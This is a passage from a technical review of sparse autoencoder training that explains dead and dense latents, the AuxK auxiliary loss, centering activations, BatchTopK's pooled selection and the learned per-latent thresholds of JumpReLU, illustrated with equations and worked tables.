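This is the ReLU gradient without $\lambda$, but the condition for receiving it is stricter. In the example, A and C receive a gradient and D does not. If D comes third on every token, its encoder and decoder weights never change, even if its direction could have become useful.

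Under TopK, which latents get used depends heavily on chance early in training. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* describes this problem for small image models with $k = 15$. In the first few passes over the data, training assigns individual units to groups of similar examples, then keeps selecting and strengthening those units while the others stay as they were. Makhzani and Frey therefore started at $k = 100$, so that every unit had a fair chance of selection, and lowered $k$ steadily to 15 over the first half of training. However, Simon and colleagues note that lowering $k$ during training can also kill live latents.

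The problem gets worse in wider SAEs. In an SAE with 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent fires on about one token in 65,000. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, so the average latent would learn from about two tokens per batch. A latent that starts out firing much less often than average may learn from none.

A latent that dies because others outrank it is easier to revive than one that dies from an L1 penalty. Its pre-activation has not been pushed below zero and may still be positive on many tokens. The latent can become active again without any change to its own weights if the pre-activations ranked above it shrink.

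### AuxK

Gao and colleagues' main countermeasure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles Anthropic's ghost gradients. During training they flag dead latents with their usual 10-million-token test. On each token they take the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and pick the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. The decoder turns the values of these latents into a second reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$, whose target is the error. The full loss is

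$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

In effect, the dead latents go through their own TopK selection, which excludes live latents and keeps 512 latents instead of 32. A selected dead latent $j$ with a positive pre-activation receives the gradient $-2\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j \cdot (\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}})$, so its pre-activation rises when its direction matches something that the live latents missed. Once the pre-activation rises enough to rank among the top $k$ on some token, the latent is alive again.

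*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version of the auxiliary term with 256 dead latents and a much shorter window of 1,000 tokens. It treats the error as a fixed target, so the term's gradient reaches only the dead latents and their decoder columns. The live part of the dictionary therefore can't change to make the error easier for the dead latents to reconstruct.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training, far less than ghost gradients did, because both reconstructions share one pass through the encoder, which accounts for most of the computation. Gao and colleagues set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the length of the activation vector, and found that results did not depend much on either $k_{\text{aux}}$ or $\alpha$. They also rescale the auxiliary error on each token because the size of the residual changes during training.

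The usual implementation of AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so one with a negative pre-activation on every input contributes nothing to $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ and gets no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces this ReLU with a leaky version, which lets a small signal through for negative values. In an artificial test with latents whose pre-activations were held below zero, the standard form gave them a gradient of exactly zero and the leaky form gave them a nonzero gradient. The test confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how many latents the change would revive in a real SAE.

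### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

The other measure needs no extra computation. Gao and colleagues choose each latent's decoder direction at random and initialize its encoder with the same direction. The two can then diverge during training.

A small calculation suggests why this helps. Suppose that at the start of training a latent's encoder direction has length one and the input has a component of 3 along it, so the latent's value is 3. If the decoder has the same direction, the latent reduces the squared error by 9, so it is useful the first time it fires. If the decoder has an unrelated random direction, the latent adds a vector of length 3 that matches nothing in the input, and the squared error grows by about 9. Gradient descent then lowers the latent's pre-activation, and the latent soon drops out of the top $k$.

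### What OpenAI measured

Gao and colleagues tested AuxK and matching directions on SAEs with 2 million latents, trained on GPT-2 small with $k = 32$. Without either measure, up to 90% of the latents were dead. With one or both, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally declined. Gao and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the combination. In a separate test with about 131,000 latents, matching directions also reduced the reconstruction error substantially.

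The largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. With both measures in place, 7% of its latents, or more than a million, were dead. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train this SAE until its error stopped falling. A longer run might have lowered the share further, since dead latents tended to revive during training in the smaller test.

These low numbers shouldn't be credited to the activation function. Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU, gated and ProLU SAEs for comparison (ProLU is an early relative of JumpReLU), and these generally had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. The comparison SAEs had countermeasures too. On GPT-2 small, their dead latents were resampled four times during training, and on GPT-4 they were trained with Anthropic's reweighted L1 penalty and a gradual increase in $\lambda$. The experiments support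 the conclusion that most latents in a TopK SAE can die without countermeasures, and that good countermeasures exist for every design tested.

Later work on other kinds of models also found that AuxK helps and that more latents die when $k$ is small. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini for a study of medical search. An embedding is a single vector that summarizes a whole passage. The paper counts a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training documents or training queries.

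| $k$ | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| 128 | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| 256 | 4.1% | not tested |

The figures are averages over three runs. The runs with AuxK varied so much that the difference between 0.4% and 2.0% means little, but the drop from 29.4% is far larger than that variation.

Training can also end before AuxK has revived all the dead latents. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used AuxK with the standard 512 dead latents and found that SAEs with a small $k$ took much longer to clear their dead latents, especially when they were wide. Some of the sparsest SAEs never had their whole dictionary in use.

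### Latents that are dead before training starts

AuxK works on latents that lose the contest but could plausibly win it. Latents killed by activation outliers, the large and nearly constant entries that Simon and colleagues blame for the deaths on AlphaFold3, have no such chance. To predict how many latents will die this way, Simon and colleagues split a latent's pre-activation into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{signal}}$$

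Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector. The shift is the same for every input, and outliers make it much larger than the variation between inputs. A latent with a large negative shift then never has a pre-activation above zero. Under TopK, a latent with a small positive shift can also die, because its pre-activation is above zero but always ranks below those of latents with larger shifts.

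The severity of the problem depends on the ratio $R = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\| / \|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. With random encoder directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the shifts follow a bell curve across latents with standard deviation $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{d}$, and a typical latent's signal varies across inputs with standard deviation $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, the largest signal reaches about $C = 4.26$ of its standard deviations. A latent whose shift lies further below zero than that has no input to rescue it. Dividing one standard deviation by the other removes $d$ and gives

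$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{R}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{R}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $u$. The term $t_k$ accounts for the higher bar that TopK sets. It is 2.42 for $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the setting Simon and colleagues used most. The formulas then give these death rates at initialization:

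| $R$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The first column levels off at 50% because half of all random directions point away from the mean. In the second column, the same 64 latents are eventually selected on every token, and all the others are dead.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial data, where the death rate always rose with $R$, and then on 454 model-layer combinations from language, image, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $R$ and the death rate was 0.82 for latents that never rose above zero and 0.89 for those that were outranked by other latents in TopK. The formulas had no parameters fitted to the data. AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both have an $R$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, as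 the table predicts. The formula for the first column somewhat overestimates the death rate in layers where extreme activations are common, because an occasional very large signal can activate a latent that would otherwise be dead.

### Why training is slow to revive them

An SAE could in principle repair the damage by learning $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ as its bias, which it subtracts from every input. In artificial data with $R = 20$, latents that were dead only because they never ranked in the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, as the pre-activations of the selected latents shrank. For latents whose pre-activations were always negative, revival depended on the bias, and they stayed dead permanently when Simon and colleagues froze it.

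The bias learns slowly partly because its gradient doesn't grow with the size of the outlier. The gradient for an encoder weight does, because it includes the input as a factor, so the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first. Little error then remains to push the bias toward the mean. At $R$ of 5 or less, the bias covered about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At $R$ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

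In these experiments, AuxK helped by preventing new deaths. It did not speed up the bias, and it could not revive latents stuck below zero. As the selected latents' activations shrink, the threshold for entering the top $k$ falls, but the same downward shift pushes some borderline latents below zero. AuxK gives dead latents with positive pre-activations enough gradient to stay positive. This helped a lot at $R$ between 10 and 20, but much less at 30 and above, where most of the latents stuck below zero had started there.

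### Centering the activations

The remedy is to set the bias to the center of the activations before training, so that every shift is zero. At initialization, this cut dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. In a longer comparison on one ESM3 layer, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training with no countermeasure and about 25% with AuxK, while the share stayed near zero with centering. The extra live latents were useful, since a centered SAE with 2,048 latents had a good detector for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE four times as wide.

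The effect of centering depends on which center is subtracted. In four of the models, a few tokens have enormous activations that pull the average away from most of the others. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, subtracting the average raised the death rate from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced it to zero.

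After centering, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization on Evo1, a genomic model. Four of the 4,096 principal components of its activations carry 99% of the variance, so TopK selects the few latents aligned with those directions for nearly every token. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed these deaths, but it also makes the reconstruction loss weight errors in low-variance directions as heavily as errors in high-variance ones.

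The mechanism isn't specific to TopK, since latents can get stuck at zero in any design that sets low pre-activations to zero. With JumpReLU, centering cut dead latents from 63% to none on the image model DINOv2-L. It also removed all dead latents on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but those SAEs had more than 640 latents active per input, against a target of 64. Centering also helped ReLU SAEs, though a strong L1 penalty could still kill about 80% of the latents in a centered SAE that had started with none dead. Simon and colleagues did not analyze these deaths from sparsity pressure in detail.

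The outlier account explains less for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Gao and colleagues already set the initial bias to the geometric median, so outliers are an unlikely cause of the 90% death rate on GPT-2 small. A better explanation is that 2 million latents compete to be among the 32 active on each token.

### Dense solutions at large k

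Outliers can cause latents to fire too often, but these dense latents also appear in TopK SAEs trained on well-centered activations, where the choice of $k$ has a large effect.

Under TopK, the loss does not penalize a latent for firing. The only drawback is that the latent takes one of the $k$ places, which another latent could have used. With $k = 32$, the latent ranked 33rd might have removed a good deal of error. The latent ranked 513th would remove very little when $k = 512$, so a latent can fire on most tokens with almost no effect on the error.

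Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an SAE imitates principal component analysis, which finds the fixed set of directions that captures the most variance in a dataset. The SAE could learn the $k$ best directions and use the same ones on every token. This works poorly for small $k$, since different tokens need different directions. But as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activations, which is 768 for GPT-2 small, a fixed set captures nearly all the variance.

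To look for such solutions, Gao and colleagues averaged the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. They found many dense latents from about $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$. Part of this is arithmetic. An SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$ has an average firing frequency of 25%, so the average latent is dense by the usual 10% standard. But a wide SAE has room to spread 512 places over tens of thousands of latents, and the change at $k = 512$ showed up in other measurements as well:

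- Adding latents reduced the reconstruction error much less than at smaller $k$.
- Removing a single latent had affected fewer of the model's output predictions as $k$ rose, but at 512 this trend reversed.
- The latents were noticeably harder to interpret, although Gao and colleagues offer this only as an informal impression.

However, an automated measure that searches for short token patterns that predict when a latent fires rated the latents of the SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$ as easy to explain. A latent that fires on a large share of tokens is easy to predict because a pattern that matches almost anything will usually be right, so good scores on this measure can hide a dense solution.

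The dense regime began when $k$ was a third of the activation vector's length and was pronounced at two thirds. If the regime depends on that proportion, the limit on $k$ would be higher for larger models, whose vectors have several thousand entries. The frequency test covered only GPT-2 small.

### The recurring dense latents of GPT-2 small

A few dense latents remain even when $k$ is small. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents by hand in SAEs trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the same ones kept turning up:

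| Latent | Share of tokens | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | about 40% | More strongly toward the end of the context |
| Early position | about 35% | More strongly toward the beginning, except on the first token |
| First token | about 30% | Very strongly on the first token, weakly on many others |
| Repetition | about 20% | Most strongly on repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves |

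The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so these four account for $0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.25$ of the active latents on an average token. That is 4% of them at $k = 32$ and 1% at $k = 128$, so the recurring dense latents take up little of the SAE's capacity. The first-token and repetition latents each seem always to have a partner with a nearly opposite decoder direction, which the total excludes. Gao and colleagues suspect these pairs are a symptom of failed optimization.

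The two position latents are easy to interpret, and how often they fire depends partly on the TopK rule. Their values change gradually with position, and Gao and colleagues think that TopK probably cuts off the lower ones. A latent with a value of 1.5 fires on a token where the cutoff is 1.2 but not on one where it is 2. These latents rank high enough to fire on 40% and 35% of tokens, but the same directions might be active on more tokens in an SAE without a fixed number of active latents.

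The first-token latent is harder to explain. All the SAEs were trained on passages of 64 tokens, so only 1.6% of tokens are first tokens. The latent fires on 30% of tokens, so about 95% of its activations must be on other tokens. Its value is typically between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens and much smaller elsewhere, where its activations have no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these weak activations are interference from other directions that overlap slightly with the first-token direction. If so, the latent represents something real but rare, and nearly all of its measured density is noise large enough to get into the top $k$.

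Fixing the number of active latents at $k$ can let in such noise, because every token must use $k$ latents even if it needs fewer. Tokens differ in how many they need. Gao and colleagues found that first tokens are by far the easiest to reconstruct, relative to the size of their activations, and that later tokens get progressively harder, perhaps because more features are active there. They thought a fixed number per token was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average. BatchTopK does this by setting one total for the whole batch.

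## BatchTopK: a fixed number of active latents per batch

Gao and colleagues list the fixed $k$ first among their method's limitations. The next month, the forum post *BatchTopK* (July 2024) described a way to constrain only the average number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) tested it more widely. The method keeps the encoder and decoder of a TopK SAE and changes only the selection rule.

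### One total for the whole batch

A BatchTopK SAE ranks the pre-activations of all latents on all $b$ tokens of a batch together and keeps the $b \times k$ largest. It fixes only this total, so $k$ need not be a whole number.

If the two tokens from the earlier TopK example form a batch and $k$ is again 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both columns.

| Latent | Token 1 | Token 2 | TopK keeps it on | BatchTopK keeps it on |
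|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 0.9 | both tokens | token 1 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.2 | neither | neither |
| C | 2.2 | 0.4 | token 1 | token 1 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.7 | token 2 | both tokens |

Token 1 now has three active latents and token 2 has one. If the decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors, a latent with the right value $f$ removes $f^2$ from the squared error. Replacing A's 0.9 on token 2 with D's 1.7 on token 1 lowers the total error by $2.89 - 0.81 = 2.08$. A now fires half as often as under TopK and D twice as often, but the firing frequencies of all latents still sum to 2.

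### A single threshold after training

In BatchTopK, a latent's value on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This does no harm during training, but it is inconvenient when researchers use the trained autoencoder, because the same sentence could activate different latents in different batches. Training batches also mix tokens from many texts, whereas a researcher often runs a single text whose tokens resemble each other.

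Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They take the smallest value that survives the selection in each batch and average it over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) : f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is a batch and $\mathbf{x}_t$ is one of its tokens. After training, a latent keeps its value if that value is at least $\theta$ and outputs zero otherwise, which makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates $\theta$ from statistics collected during training, while *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) chooses the $\theta$ that makes the expected number of active latents equal $k$.

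The switch has little effect on reconstruction. In the original post it slightly improved the results, which would make sense if each batch's cutoff is a noisy version of one underlying threshold. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* found that a BatchTopK SAE's explained variance was 0.0013 higher with a constant threshold than with the top $k$ latents selected on each token.

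A latent's firing frequency can still shift after training if its values lie near the cutoff, because the fixed threshold $\theta$ is an average of the cutoffs from different batches. Suppose the cutoff is 1.8 in half the batches and 2.2 in the other half, so that $\theta = 2$. A latent that always takes the value 1.9 when its concept appears fires on half of those tokens during training and on none afterwards, while one that always takes the value 2.1 goes from half to all. This effect is probably small, since the cutoff should vary little with thousands of tokens per batch.

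A change of text could matter more, because nothing keeps the average L0 at $k$ once a threshold replaces the ranking. On text that produces larger pre-activations than the training data, more latents clear the threshold, so L0 and the latents' firing frequencies rise. A histogram made after the switch describes the SAE with its threshold on one particular dataset, and its frequencies need not add up to the $k$ used in training.

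### Llama Scope's conversion and its falling k

An SAE trained with ordinary TopK can be converted the same way. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained with TopK and then switched to JumpReLU with one threshold per SAE. After the switch, a token activates every latent above the threshold, even if there are more than $k$, and no longer activates weak latents just to reach $k$.

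However, the weights were trained with a different rule. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, a TopK SAE's explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511 under a constant threshold. The BatchTopK post reports much worse results from swapping TopK and BatchTopK after training. An SAE trained with either one performed poorly with the other. The two results differ on the size of the loss, and neither source explains what determines it.

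*Llama Scope* also changed the start of training, setting $k$ to the length of the activation vector, 4,096, and lowering it to the target over the first 10% of steps. At a width of 32,768, the average latent initially fires on one token in eight. This schedule serves the same purpose as Makhzani and Frey's falling $k$. *Llama Scope* used no auxiliary loss.

Its targets were for about 10% of latents to be inactive and fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. The limit on dense latents is lenient. At a width of 32,768, 2% is about 655 latents, and if each fired on 10% of tokens, they would average about 65 active latents per token. An SAE with a lower L0 than that meets the limit automatically. At a width of 131,072, so does any SAE with an L0 below about 262.

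### What the original comparison measured

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens per SAE and $k$ values of 16, 32 and 64. They measured the reconstruction error and how much the language model's predictions worsened when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

BatchTopK did better than TopK on both models, with few exceptions. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU and did less damage to predictions at every $k$. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every $k$ but did less damage to predictions only at $k = 16$.

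The comparison may be somewhat unfair to JumpReLU, because Bussmann and colleagues stopped training at one billion tokens. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post by a *Sparse but Wrong* co-author, the original JumpReLU recipe needs around 2 billion tokens, and L0 hardly falls during the first billion. The post also says that most practitioners use BatchTopK because it is easy to train.

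The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with the fewest were mostly the marker that opens each sequence, where the model has read nothing yet. This marker explains little of the improvement, because sequences were 128 tokens long and using one latent instead of 32 on the marker gives each of the other 127 tokens only 0.24 extra latents on average. Most of the benefit presumably comes from differences among ordinary tokens.

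Bussmann and colleagues published no counts of dead or dense latents and no histogram of how often latents fire. They kept AuxK with its usual settings, so they evidently did not expect pooling to prevent latents from dying. In the forum post, they used a very short window, treating a latent as dead after five batches without firing, or about 20,000 tokens. In the widest SAE with the smallest $k$, the average latent fires about 13 times in that window. A latent that fires a twentieth as often would be silent in about half of all windows, so AuxK was also training latents that were rare but not dead.

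*SynthSAEBench* later found, using synthetic data, that the number of dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs rose at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. The paper takes this as a sign that training settles into poor local minima.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) independently proposed nearly the same rule and criticized BatchTopK for doing nothing about underused latents. Its Feature Choice design makes every latent fire in every batch, so none are dead by construction. However, a latent for a rare concept then has to fire on something else in every batch where the concept is absent.

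### Which latents pooling favours

The original paper didn't measure how pooling changes the frequency histogram, so the effect mostly has to be inferred. Under BatchTopK, a latent is active only if its value is large for the whole batch, rather than for its token as in TopK.

BatchTopK should keep strong dense latents about as readily as TopK does. A latent that takes a value of 20 on nearly every token clears the cutoff under both methods, and neither penalizes it. BatchTopK may affect weak dense latents differently. For example, most firings of the first-token latent in GPT-2 small are weak, and a common cutoff would remove any that fall below it.

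The same cutoff could kill weak latents that are useful. A latent whose activation never exceeds 1.5 will never fire if the cutoff stays near 1.7, though under TopK it could have fired on tokens where fewer than k other latents had higher activations. Tokens with large activation vectors also get more of the batch's active latents simply because of their scale. The BatchTopK post normalized the inputs first, which should reduce this effect.

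The encoder bias can only crudely compensate for the lack of a separate threshold for each latent, because a higher bias helps a latent pass the common threshold but also inflates its value on every token where it fires. *Sparse but Wrong* found that encoder biases varied far more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs, and suggests that the biases may be compensating for a threshold that gets no gradient of its own.

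In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call the pooled selection an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with extreme values displace weaker ones that fire more steadily. They score each latent over the batch, for instance by the square root of its summed squared pre-activations, keep only the $k\ell$ latents with the highest scores, and apply BatchTopK to those. On one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, the best scoring rules gave two to three times as many latents above the 10% mark as plain BatchTopK.

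This is weak evidence that BatchTopK suppresses dense latents, because the smaller pool of eligible latents itself raises firing frequencies. With $\ell = 5$, the $5k$ eligible latents in each batch must account for $k$ firings per token, so the average eligible latent must fire on 20% of the batch. Unexplained variance also rose from 2.5% to 4.7% in the $\ell = 5$ SAEs with the best scoring rules. A test on artificial data with known frequencies and strengths could have answered the question, but the new SAEs trained badly on it, while BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance.

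### What happens when L0 is wrong

BatchTopK makes the average L0 easy to set. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that there is a right value for L0, and that SAEs trained at another value learn wrong directions. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

Its main toy model has 50 features at right angles to each other in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common appears on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%, their appearances are correlated at random, and 11 are present on an average input. BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents gave these results:

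| L0 in training | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features, and latents for frequent features are the worst |
| 11 | Every feature correctly |
| 18 | Many correct latents, along with some that mix features |

When an SAE is trained at too low an L0, mixing features lowers its reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0, so selecting by reconstruction error would favor the incorrect SAE.

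A short calculation shows where the reward comes from. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ makes the cut. Tilt its direction slightly toward feature $j$, from $\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{d}_i + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{d}_j$, rescaled to length one. The squared error along the two features becomes

$$E(\varepsilon) = \frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}, \qquad E'(0) = -2\,m_i m_j$$

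With both strengths at 1, a tilt of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the error on such a token from 1 to 0.80. On a token that contains only feature $i$, the tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.01. The gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the harm to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error if the first kind of token occurs at all. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the true features even if it starts at them.

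The proof omits biases and predicts only positive admixtures of other features. In the experiments, which include biases, latents took on a positive component of features that tended to appear with their own, a negative component of features that tended not to, and no component of uncorrelated features.

What the SAE learns also depends on whether L0 reaches the right value from above or below during training. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. This favours schedules like *Llama Scope*'s, which lower L0 to the target.

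The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* uses two indirect signs of whether L0 is right. The first is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when mixing puts shared components into many latents. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. The second is sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents.

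On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200. The similarity measure rose sharply just below that point. Most of the public SAEs the paper surveyed have an L0 under 100. The 200 figure is approximate, because the similarity curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

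If this is right, many published frequency histograms come from SAEs with too few active latents per token. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, raising L0 from 50 to 200 raises the average firing frequency from 0.15% to 0.61%, and the maximum possible number of dense latents from just under 500 to just under 2,000. Because a low L0 spreads frequent features across the latents of other features, the language model may also have dense signals that don't appear as dense latents in the histogram. This last point is an inference from the toy model, as the paper did not count dense latents.

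Perhaps no single L0 suits every latent. In a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 750, most decoder directions overlapped less with typical inputs than at an L0 of 200, but some overlapped very strongly. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that the common threshold may have been too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs trained with a later Anthropic recipe did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high, possibly because each latent has its own threshold.

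## JumpReLU: a learned threshold and a direct penalty on L0

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, along with the encoder and decoder, whereas a converted BatchTopK SAE uses the same threshold for every latent. The penalty used to train the JumpReLU thresholds depends on how many latents are active, not on how strongly they fire.

### The function

For a latent with pre-activation $z$ and threshold $\theta > 0$, the activation function is

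$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is a step function, equal to one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. As shown earlier, a gated SAE with tied weights computes the same function.

The noisy latent from the discussion of gated SAEs shows why the threshold helps.

| Activation function | Output at $z = 5$ (present) | Output at $z = 0.8$ (absent) |
|---|---|---|
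| ReLU | 5 | 0.8 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 1 | 4 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with $\theta = 1$ | 5 | 0 |

Only the threshold removes the false positive without shrinking the correct value. It also takes little compute, because it only compares each latent with that latent's own threshold, whereas TopK has to rank latents against each other.

### A loss that counts firings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the SAE with

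$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

The sum is L0, the number of active latents. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't fall when training shrinks the encoder's outputs and lengthens the decoder's directions to match. The team kept the decoder directions at length one anyway, and later found that dropping this constraint didn't affect the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

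The threshold $\theta_i$ is hard to train because it appears only inside step functions. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and pre-activations of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3 on three tokens. Any other threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 would give the same outputs and the same loss, so the derivative with respect to the threshold is zero and ordinary gradient descent would never move it.

The L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder or decoder either, but this matters less because the thresholds control sparsity. The encoder and decoder learn only from the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE.

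### The gradient of the average loss

The loss on a few tokens is flat almost everywhere as a function of the threshold $\theta_i$, but the average loss over all possible tokens changes smoothly. If $\theta_i$ rises slightly, the latent stops firing on the small share of tokens whose pre-activations were just above the old threshold.

To see what each lost firing was worth, let $\mathbf{r}$ be the reconstruction error with latent $i$ silent. If the latent fires at exactly the threshold, it reduces the squared error by

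$$g_i(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{r}\|_2^2 - \|\mathbf{r} - \theta_i \mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2 = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r} - \theta_i^2$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(\mathbf{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, q_i(\theta_i)$$

where $q_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold, a measure of how many tokens lie very close to it. The expression in brackets compares two effects of silencing a marginal firing: the reconstruction gets worse by $g_i$ on average, and the penalty falls by $\lambda$.

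If marginal firings remove less error than $\lambda$ on average, the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold; if they remove more, training lowers it. The threshold settles where the average error removed equals $\lambda$, or where no pre-activations are close enough to move it.

### What a firing costs

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues scaled the activations so that their average squared length was 1. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, $\lambda = 0.0006$ gave an L0 of about 50, so the penalty was about 0.03 per token.

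Suppose a latent's value always matches the amount of its direction that is missing from the reconstruction. A firing at $\theta$ then removes $\theta^2$ from the squared error:

| Threshold | Error removed by a marginal firing | Penalty for firing | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | Threshold rises |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | Threshold rises |
| 0.0245 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | Threshold stays |
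| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | Threshold falls |

The threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or about 0.0245. A less reliable latent needs a higher threshold. If a quarter of its marginal firings are false positives, each adding $\theta^2$ to the error, the average gain drops to $0.75\,\theta^2 - 0.25\,\theta^2 = 0.5\,\theta^2$, and the threshold settles at about 0.035. Separate thresholds help because a single one for the whole SAE could not suit both latents.

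The penalty adds 0.0006 to the loss for each firing, regardless of its size. A firing at 0.3 removes 0.09 from the error, 150 times as much as a marginal one, but incurs the same penalty. The penalty also doesn't depend on how often the latent fires. A marginal firing is kept if it removes more than 0.0006 of error, whether the latent is active on 40% of tokens or on one in 100,000. Frequency can affect how quickly a threshold moves, through $q_i$, but it doesn't appear in the condition for where the threshold settles.

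A latent can therefore fire on every token without any extra penalty. In the accurate case above, its value need only exceed 0.0245 each time, or about 2.5% of the typical length of an activation vector. Later variants of the loss add a penalty that rises with how often a latent fires.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

The formula for the gradient requires the density of pre-activations exactly at the threshold, and a batch will almost never contain a token there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate it from tokens nearby. Their tool is a straight-through estimator, which keeps the true step function when computing the SAE's output but substitutes an artificial derivative when computing gradients:

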